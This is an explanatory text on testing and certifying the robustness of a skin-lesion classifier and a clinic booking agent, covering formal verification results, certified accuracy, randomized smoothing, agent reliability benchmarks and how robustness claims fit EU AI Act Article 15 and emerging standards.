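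The totals can also miss errors. The correct answer is usually unknown, so the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two of the problem sets address this, one with answers known in advance and the other with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. The winner's only wrong answer was in the second set.

On the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than the winner, and received no penalty. This could be a real advance, or some of the proofs could be wrong. The proposers of this set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so, as Ladner and colleagues note, it may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

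Even a tool without bugs usually assumes exact arithmetic and ignores the rounding that can change close decisions on a phone. A proof for a contract should therefore state the number format it covers and require a margin larger than the rounding error. It also makes sense to confirm the results with a second, independently written tool. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

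### Certified accuracy

A proof for one photograph is weak evidence of a product's robustness, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved that the answer is stable. The first condition is necessary because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The program that always answers "refer" scores only 30% by this measure.

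Ladner and colleagues give figures for current networks whose developers trained them to be easy to verify. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| Images and largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided when time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
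| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The true share of images with a correct and stable answer lies between 66.0% and 72.6% in the first row and between 60.3% and 74.6% in the second, depending on how the undecided images would turn out. The wider network, in the second row, has the lower certified accuracy but could be more robust.

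Certified accuracy is far lower than accuracy measured under attack. The best CIFAR-10 result from 2024 was 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255, with about 94% on unaltered images. Some of the gap exists because attacks can miss counterexamples and proofs can fail on images that are stable. The rest comes from training the network for proof, which typically penalises it for the worst case that interval bounds allow. This keeps the bounds tight but leaves the network less free to fit the data. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared several of these methods and found that plain interval training is among the best when ordinary accuracy has priority, while two newer methods lead when guarantees have priority.

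Another approach builds the guarantee into the network by limiting how fast its scores can change as the input changes. The top answer's lead over the runner-up then gives a proven minimum size for any input change that alters the answer, without a separate verifier. The sampled estimates of steepness described earlier, by contrast, can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to networks with over a billion parameters, but as the networks grew further, they gained ordinary accuracy and lost certified accuracy, because the dataset was too small for them.

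### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large for a verifier, randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

The guarantee follows from a formula by Cohen and colleagues. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits them with the strongest known guarantee of this type. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can make another answer win. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all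 values.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the answer "refer". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that answer is at least 0.89. Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, so the vote is stable for any change shorter than 0.31. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample made the majority look larger than it is. If a clinic certified 1,000 photographs this way, it should allow for about one faulty certificate.

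The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original classifier, so the clinic would have to use the vote in practice, which means running the network many times per photograph. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes networks with built-in limits as needing little compute, and smoothing as needing much more but performing better.

Noise also makes images harder to classify, so recent methods first remove it with a generative model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) used this approach to raise certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a distance of 1.25. Larger images take more computation to certify, so *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified a random sample of only 250 ImageNet photographs, with a sampling error of up to six percentage points either way.

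### Blur, new cameras and new patients

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they cover changes nobody is worried about. If a lamp raises every colour value in a photograph by ten steps, the change is five times the limit of 2/255. For a photograph with 120,000 values, the length of that change by the measure used in smoothing is about 13.6, or 44 times the distance of 0.31 in the example. A change of 0.31 spread evenly over the photograph alters each value by less than a quarter of a step, which no one could see.

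Increasing ε until the ball includes the lamp's effect doesn't help much. The ball would also include every other pattern of ten-step changes, even those an attacker would choose. The network would probably fail on one of those, and the clinic still wouldn't know whether it can handle the lamp. Verification also doesn't cover new patients, whose photographs lie outside the balls around the test photographs. Wang and colleagues therefore associate verification with deliberate attacks.

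One solution is to change the set of inputs that the proof covers. ISO/IEC suggests verifying robustness to environmental conditions through "relevant proxy specifications". For blur, a developer could add a layer in front of the network that mixes the sharp photograph with a heavily blurred copy, in a proportion t between 0 and 1. The inputs then depend on one variable instead of 120,000, and a proof covers every mixture. The mixture only approximates real blur, so the developer should also test the network on some photographs taken with an unsteady hand.

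The 2026 competition included two sets of this kind. In one, a generative model slants handwritten digits by varying amounts before a classifier reads them. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs cover the slanted digits that the generative model can produce, so they are only as realistic as the model. The other set concerns a moving indoor camera, and the winner proved 93 of 100 properties. But the movements were as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a person holding a phone moves it between two pictures.

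A second reply combines proof with sampling. Suppose the clinic draws 2,000 photographs at random from those its patients send in, and a verifier proves that 1,840 of them, or 92%, keep their correct answer at every blur setting. The clinic can then be 95% confident that the share among all such photographs is at least 91%. The proofs cover every blur setting, and random sampling lets the clinic extend the result to photographs that nobody examined. This is close to the probabilistic definition by Mangal and colleagues. The draft of 24029-3, on statistical methods, lists 24029-2 among its normative references, so ISO/IEC evidently expects people to use the two parts together.

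The combination answers the objection about new patients only as long as they resemble the earlier ones. A proof about the network cannot rule out future changes in cameras. If a new phone smooths skin, for example, the sample no longer represents the photographs coming in, and the clinic has to draw a new sample.

### Requirements that are practical to prove

Proof works best for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. The aircraft collision avoidance networks in the competition have five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the properties cover whole ranges of these values instead of small regions around test cases. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each. Collins Aerospace also contributed a network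 that estimates how long an aircraft component will last. Its requirements include a limit on how much the estimate may change when sensor readings are off by 5% to 40%. Seven tools solved all 62 problems for this network.

The skin classifier's image network is a much worse candidate, but a later step in the same system might be a good one. Suppose a small network combines the image's risk score with the patient's age and the mole's diameter. The clinic could require: "For every age from 18 to 100 and every diameter from 1 to 30 millimetres, a higher risk score shall never change the decision from 'refer' to 'no referral'." A tester could easily miss a narrow range of ages where this fails, but a verifier would find it. The competition's new specification format can directly express this property, which compares two runs of the same network.

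For the image network itself, the choice depends on the threat:

| Requirement | Is proof practical? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of a small network stay within limits for all permitted inputs | Yes | The inputs are few and their ranges are known |
| A small network's output never falls when a given input rises | Yes | The same, if the tool can compare two runs |
| No invisible change to a photograph can alter the answer | Partly | Tools can certify many photographs, but ordinary accuracy suffers |
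| The answer stays the same for any amount of blur up to a limit | Partly | It works for an artificial blur with one setting, on sampled photographs |
| Accuracy stays above a minimum on new phones or new patients | No | Nobody can write the set of future photographs as a formula |

The requirement drafted earlier for the skin classifier excludes deliberate attacks, so the clinic has little reason to give up ordinary accuracy for the third row. It would do better to spend the money on photographs from more patients. An insurer that pays for treatment based on a photograph might decide differently, because a claimant could profit from altering the photograph.

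Anyone who requires a proof should specify the network version, the set of inputs, the property, the tool and the time limit for each case. They also have to state in the contract how to treat an inconclusive result. Counting it as a failure is safer for patients and gives the supplier a reason to build a network that a tool can verify.

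## Measuring robustness in language models and agents

Suppose the clinic adds an AI agent that books appointments for patients whom the skin classifier refers. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as the clinic's calendar, though the term has no standard definition (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). Methods for testing classifiers need several changes to suit such a system.

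Patients can phrase a request however they like, so a test can only sample the possible wordings. A tester can measure blur in an image in pixels, but has no similar scale for the difference between "I'd like an appointment on Friday morning" and "fri am pls, not the same dr as last time".

Several answers can also be right. If Tuesday at 10:00 and Wednesday at 11:30 are both free and suit the patient, the agent may book either. Under a stability requirement, a switch between them would wrongly count as a failure. Testers can instead check what the agent did. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, software checks after each conversation whether the company's database is in the state it should be in. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), whose tasks include scheduling, likewise evaluates agents by the end state and ignores differences in their text.

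The same request can produce different results. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and even with this randomness turned off, rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can change the output. A difference between one ordinary run and one perturbed run may be due to chance, so a tester has to repeat both.

Finally, the agent depends on other software. A calendar can time out, return half a list or rename a field after an update.

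### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that covers most of these problems. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures in all, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, averaged over tasks |
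| | Types of action, and order of actions (two measures) | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs |
| | Resources, such as cost and time | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |
| Robustness | Tool faults, environment, and prompt wording (three measures) | min(perturbed accuracy / baseline accuracy, 1) |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
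| | Discrimination | The share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it does |

The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score.

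Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, which accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a clinic tests two booking agents on the same ten requests, and each succeeds in 60% of runs. The first always handles the same six requests and fails on the other four, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second succeeds in three of five runs on every request, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The clinic could send the four requests the first agent fails on to a receptionist, but it couldn't tell in advance when the second would fail.

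An earlier version of this formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, even if four of five succeeded. *New Paper*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of the preprint, gives a range of 30% to 75%, which predates the correction and isn't comparable with current scores.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the remaining 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

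Each agent attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. To test prompt robustness, another model rewrote each instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For environment robustness, the team changed the format of the data and the tools, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". For fault robustness, software made some tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors or incomplete data.

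These are the scores across both benchmarks, from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's own dashboard:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to environment changes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to prompt wording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

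Rewording lowered accuracy the most of the three perturbations, especially on GAIA. One agent in Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* answered 71.5% of the original questions correctly, and its wording score of 0.89 means it answered about 64% of the rephrased ones correctly. On τ-bench, most of the newer models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline task allows few valid sequences of actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

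A wording test is fair only if the rewritten request keeps the original meaning, which is easy to get wrong. In one of the team's examples, a customer who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who wants "nothing before 11 AM". If the only free seat is on a 10:30 departure, offering it would be sensible under the original wording but wrong under the new one. This example comes from a stronger level of rewriting than the one used for the scores.

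The near-perfect scores for tool faults may be due in large part to a mild test. The published pseudocode selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, then makes up to three attempts to recover each one, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no faults in about 81% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully but struggle with wording. I find the part about wording convincing, but a test with so few faults would give little evidence of how well models handle technical failures.

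### One ratio, and what the cap hides

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of ordinary runs and had an environment score of 0.919, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its accuracy with altered formats was therefore about 0.919 × 79.5 = 73.1%, and the calculation is:

min(73.1 / 79.5, 1) = 0.919

Since there were 26 tasks, the loss of 6.4 percentage points amounts to fewer than two tasks, which could easily be chance.

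The same model scored 1.000 for both tool faults and wording, so its robustness is (1.000 + 0.919 + 1.000) / 3 = 0.973. Because of the cap, a score of 1.000 means only that accuracy didn't fall, so accuracy with rephrased instructions could have been 79.5% or 90%. A rise to 90% would matter because it would show that the agent is sensitive to wording or that the original instructions were unclear.

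The cap also lowers the average score when ratios vary by chance. If perturbation doesn't affect an agent but two tests happen to give ratios of 0.95 and 1.05, the capped scores average 0.975 instead of 1. But without the cap, a ratio of 1.1 for tool faults could cancel out a ratio of 0.9 for wording. A tester can keep the cap and avoid most of its drawbacks by reporting both accuracies beside the score.

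Like other ratios, the robustness score can be high even for an agent that often fails. The most robust agent on the dashboard scores 0.99 but succeeds in only 50.3% of runs.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87.

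Some of this difference comes from the formulas. An agent with an accuracy of 28% already had a robustness score of 0.95, so better models had almost no room to improve. Outcome consistency is also high for an agent that fails the same tasks every time. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored 0.80, and one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55. As a weak agent improves, it starts to succeed on some runs of tasks that it used to fail every time, so its consistency can drop.

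The practical warning still holds, because a median outcome consistency of 0.70 is low regardless of the trend. An agent with that score would fail in about one run in twelve if it succeeded equally often on every task.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They leave this score out of overall reliability because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. Instead, they propose a separate, hard constraint against any decline in safety.

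The safety score has the same weakness. An agent that does severe damage (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. One that makes a minor slip (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores only 0.975, although most clinics would prefer it. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, yet its safety score was 0.962. A language model judged the violations, so these figures may contain errors. A requirement should therefore limit severe violations directly and not rely on the safety score.

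### A different reliability from the one in ISO/IEC 25010

ISO/IEC 25010 defines reliability over a specified period. Rabanser and colleagues don't specify one, and their scores don't give the probability that an agent will work for a month without failure. They explain that such a probability needs an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, none of which exist yet for agents. They call their measures a "working operationalization" and don't claim to redefine reliability.

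Unlike ISO/IEC, Rabanser and colleagues exclude availability from reliability and include safety. They also include predictability, which has no counterpart among the ISO/IEC sub-characteristics of reliability. Tool faults probably belong under fault tolerance if the calendar is part of the product, and under robustness if another company runs it. An agent that fails on one in five repeated runs has a problem with functional correctness, even if it is perfectly robust, because the circumstances don't change between runs. A supplier who advertises "reliability of 0.87" should therefore say which scheme the number comes from.

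In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) accept that agents need new measurements, but argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a described range of operation and documented evidence. The evidence applies only to the configuration the supplier tested, so after a change of model, prompt or tool, the supplier has to retest whatever the change affects.

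In a submission to NIST, Princeton University proposed the scheme as a way to measure the reliability properties in the agency's AI Risk Management Framework.

### Simple questions, sixteen times in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which a team at Google published in November, presents a test that combines repetition with variation. It has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the names, the order of clauses or the layout, and they need the same skill as the original but may have a different answer.

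Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. From the results they calculated the chance that four runs of all four prompts in a family, 16 answers in total, would all be right. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The table shows four of the 18 models:

| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt, all right | Four tries at each of four prompts, all right |
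|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The last column reflects consistency, robustness and basic ability together, because a model that always gets one prompt wrong fails the whole family. The difference between the first two columns measures consistency alone. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely drops when prompts are repeated, so most of its failures are on prompts it gets wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna's score drops 14 points. On average across the models, prompts failed every time and run-to-run variation each account for roughly half of the shortfall.

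Robustness is harder to measure here because the variants are about as difficult as the originals, rather than disturbed versions of an ordinary condition. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 95.6% of originals and 93.2% of variants, so a ratio like the one Rabanser and colleagues use would be 0.97. Its family score is 80.5%, because one failure on any prompt loses the whole family. A ratio of averages can therefore be close to 1 even when one family in five contains a wording or layout that makes the model fail. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three prompts.

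Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% isn't an error rate for everyday use. People who checked the original questions without tools were right 90.8% of the time, less often than any of the five best models. Nobody has tested people on all 16 answers.

The type of input also matters for a booking agent. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers in the test, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text. An agent that reads photographed referral letters therefore faces the hardest part of the test, which an agent that reads only messages avoids.

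Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues as agreeing with them, and both found that accuracy on a single try conceals failures on repetition. But newer results make it less certain that reliability is improving slowly. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, single-try accuracy rose by 7.7 points and the family score by 24. Multiplying many probabilities exaggerates improvements as well as failures, so whether reliability seems to lag depends partly on the measure. The exam also has no tools and only one step per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's near-perfect consistency on simple questions is good news for a clinic, but it doesn't show that an agent can complete a ten-step booking as reliably.

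### A requirement for a booking agent

The clinic could combine these methods in one requirement, again with invented numbers and no allowance yet for sampling error.

1. Scope: The agent books, moves and cancels skin appointments for adult patients who write in English. The supplier shall name the model version, reasoning setting, instructions and tools, and test that configuration.
2. Success: A run succeeds if the calendar ends up with the right appointment for the right patient and no other change. Any free time that meets the patient's stated limits is right. If no such time exists, passing the request to a receptionist is a success. Refusing or passing on a request that the agent could have met is a failure.
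3. Ordinary conditions: On 400 typical requests, with five runs each, at least 95% of runs shall succeed.
4. Repetition: All five runs shall succeed on at least 90% of these requests.
5. Wording: Testers shall write four more versions of each request, including typos and abbreviations, and two receptionists shall confirm that the meaning is unchanged. At least 93% of runs shall succeed, and all four versions shall succeed on at least 85% of requests.
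6. Environment: With reordered fields, renamed parameters and other date formats in the calendar, at least 93% of runs shall succeed.
7. Tool faults: In every run of this test, at least one fault shall reach the agent. The faults shall include timeouts, incomplete lists and an error message that arrives after the calendar has saved the booking. At least 90% of runs shall succeed.
8. Combination: With a new wording and a tool fault in the same run, at least 88% of runs shall succeed.
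9. Hard limits: In 3,000 further, different requests, the agent shall never change or reveal another patient's appointment.
10. Changes: After any change to the configuration in item 1, the supplier shall repeat the tests that the change could affect.

A supplier that averages 95% success can pass item 4 only if its failures are concentrated on a few requests, which a receptionist can then take over. If every request instead had the same 95% chance of success and the runs were independent, all five runs would succeed on only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of requests.

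Item 1 should include the reasoning setting because it can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when Kelly and colleagues switched the model from high to low effort. If the setting isn't specified, a supplier could test the model at high effort and deliver it at low effort.

Scoring refusals also requires a rule. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. But Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and asks a person. Item 2 follows both: the verdict depends on whether a suitable appointment existed.

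The late error message in item 7 may lead an agent to try again and book the patient twice. A simple accuracy score could miss this mistake because the patient still gets an appointment. But someone else loses a place, and the check of the whole calendar in item 2 would reveal the extra booking.

Item 8 follows *ReliabilityBench*, which varies repetition, perturbation and tool faults together. Rabanser and colleagues tested each perturbation separately, so their scores can't show whether an agent that handles a misspelt request or a timeout alone can also handle both at once.

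The requirement doesn't cover whether the agent takes the same steps each time. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar actions but vary their order, and they accept that some users will want to exclude this measure. A patient won't notice whether the agent checked Tuesday or Wednesday first. If the clinic has to audit how the agent handles personal data, it could require the agent to confirm the patient's identity before opening any record, without fixing the order of the other steps.

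## Judging whether a robustness claim meets a legal or certification requirement

Suppose a supplier writes that its skin classifier "is robust to blur". A clinic whose contract sets minimum scores can check the claim against them. An assessor judging the claim under the EU's 2024 AI Act has to start from Article 15, which sets no minimum scores.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does for certain uses in sensitive areas such as recruitment and education. A system is also high-risk if it is a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The skin classifier would probably qualify in the second way, as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system.

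### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in all three respects throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 expands on robustness by requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system itself or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.

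According to the same paragraph, a provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A second server would help the skin classifier if the first broke down. But a second copy of the same network would make the same mistake on a blurred photograph, so the backup for blur has to be something different, such as a nurse checking the picture.

Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that continues to learn produces biased outputs that influence its later inputs. Suppose the classifier adds every photograph it clears to its training data, labelled "harmless". Doctors never see those patients, so nobody corrects the label on a missed melanoma, and the classifier learns to miss similar melanomas. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

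Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no deadline. Tamponi and colleagues add that the Act doesn't settle what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should maintain one.

### The Act and the ISO/IEC definition

The Act doesn't repeat ISO/IEC's phrase "under any circumstances", and it uses the word "robustness" for a different set of problems, as a few cases from the skin classifier illustrate:

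| What happens | ISO/IEC 25059 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when patients' hands shake | Robustness | Robustness (paragraph 4) |
| A memory chip fails and the answers become erratic | Fault tolerance | Robustness (paragraph 4) |
| Someone adds faint noise so that a suspicious mole passes as harmless | Robustness and resistance | Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) |
| The classifier learns from its own wrong decisions | Functional adaptability | Robustness, as a feedback loop (paragraph 4) |

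A supplier who tests everything that ISO/IEC counts as robustness could leave out hardware faults, which Article 15 includes. The same supplier's tests against attackers would be evidence of cybersecurity under the Act. An assessor should sort test results by what the tester did to the system, not by the headings in the supplier's report.

The first row of the table is uncertain because a blurred photograph is not obviously an error, a fault or an inconsistency. Blur from an unsteady hand is arguably an error that arises from interaction with a person, and Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds "unexpected situations" to the list. If blur is too common to be unexpected, as a supplier might argue, then it is part of ordinary use, and the classifier's accuracy would have to be appropriate on blurred photographs too.

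Another difference is that ISO/IEC describes a degree, while the Act requires a level that is high enough. A classifier that is right on only 60% of photographs would breach Article 15 because its accuracy is too low, even if that rate held steady.

### "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible"

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine Article 15 of the Act from both a legal and a machine learning standpoint. One problem they raise is that paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible.

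Suppose 85% accuracy on blurred photographs is enough for the clinic's purpose, and the supplier could reach 88% by collecting another 50,000 photographs. Paragraph 1 allows the supplier to stop at 85%, but a literal reading of paragraph 4 would require it to continue. Training for robustness can also reduce ordinary accuracy, and under the literal reading the supplier would have to accept even large losses. The two paragraphs are easier to reconcile if "possible" means possible without making the system worse at its job or unreasonably expensive. That reading is sensible, but it isn't explicit in the article, so an assessor who adopts it should say so in the assessment.

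Nolte and colleagues also find the role of accuracy unclear. Paragraph 1 makes accuracy a separate requirement, but testers usually measure robustness by the change in accuracy. If blur lowers the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, it isn't obvious whether the provider has breached one duty or two.

The Act doesn't define consistent performance either, as Nolte and colleagues observe. If the classifier's accuracy in four successive quarters is 94%, 92%, 90% and 88%, its performance could be called consistent because it stayed above a minimum of 85%, or inconsistent because it declined steadily. A provider can avoid this dispute by setting both a minimum accuracy and a maximum decline per year.

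Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets only general objectives, without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. To make it usable, they divide any robustness claim into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is the performance that has to hold. In a filter that selects videos for children, for example, letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one, so the share of approved videos that are safe matters most. In a system for spotting shoplifters, false alarms may be acceptable if it catches most thieves. The second is the set of disturbances under which that performance has to hold. "Dissimilar inputs" is too vague a description of them, since a model may cope with new data from its own field and fail completely on data from another.

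### Duties in other articles

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, supplies some of the missing detail. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers can choose the thresholds, but one who measures first and picks a threshold afterwards has a problem under Article 9, even though Article 15 mentions no threshold.

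Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. If blur lowers the skin classifier's accuracy by several points, the instructions should mention blur, even if the loss is within the provider's limit. Comparing the marketing claim with the instructions is one of the easiest checks an assessor can make.

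Annex IV lists what belongs in the technical documentation, including the metrics for robustness and the test reports, with dates and signatures. Authorities can demand this documentation, but a clinic can do so only if its contract gives it access, so it should ask for the test reports before it signs.

These articles reduce the vagueness but don't remove it. Two providers of similar classifiers could set limits of 2 and 10 percentage points on the loss from blur, document plausible reasons, and both claim to comply. The Act relies on technical standards to narrow that range.

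### What makes a standard count

Providers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but doing so gives them a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry that this presumption begins only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

Suppliers can easily blur this distinction because European bodies have adopted several ISO/IEC texts that have no such status. The quality model in 25059 is a European standard, and the overview of robustness assessment in TR 24029-1 is a European technical report. Tamponi and colleagues even call TR 24029-1 a harmonised standard, although a technical report contains no requirements that a provider could meet. At the time of its reply, the Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act. Even a true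 claim of conformity to EN ISO/IEC 25059 creates no presumption that a system satisfies Article 15.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) think standards for the Act need to include guidance on setting acceptable thresholds for the various robustness methods, depending on the context and the risks. The later draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 doesn't provide that guidance. The JRC also wants a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They prefer the approach in the Commission's request to the standards bodies, which allows specifications for individual fields and expects at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them.

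One proposal is to supplement the standards with a public repository that links known risks to recommended tests and their limits. Providers could suggest new methods between revisions of the standards, which would be especially useful for attacks, because tests for them can become outdated in a few years. The repository could also weaken the assessor's position, because a long list of acceptable methods lets a provider look for the one that gives the best result.

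The Commission uses its own checklist to decide whether to accept a standard. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence of the company that makes it. A clause that lists weak and strong attacks and lets the provider choose between them would fail the first criterion.

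The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, against the Act's article on quality management. It found the standard unsuitable because the two texts define "risk" differently and their management systems have different aims. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm. A clinic therefore cannot rely on a supplier's 42001 certificate alone as evidence that the supplier meets that article.

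### How the European standard for robustness fell behind

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. The request lists accuracy and robustness separately, as items 6 and 7, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for experts to help write the requirements. The committee, JTC 21, planned to cover both in its "AI trustworthiness framework" (18229), along with logging, transparency and human oversight.

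Part 2 of that framework originally covered both accuracy and robustness. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for the committee, reported in February that the working group had dealt with the last objections to the joint draft in January. The draft was about to go to the Commission, and then to a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote.

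By July the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. Two new projects, which DIN lists as Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, began on 4 August 2026. The new structure probably follows the request, whose items 3 to 7 cover the same five topics in the same order. Because accuracy and robustness are now separate parts, the Commission could accept one while the other is unfinished.

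DIN lists no draft for the robustness part. Its entry for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, but the summary describes a document on transparency. The entry lists an English draft dated January 2027, and anyone ordering it for robustness should check the contents first.

The separate cybersecurity standard is further along, and its draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Because the Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, assessors may have a European text covering attacks on the skin classifier before they have one covering blur.

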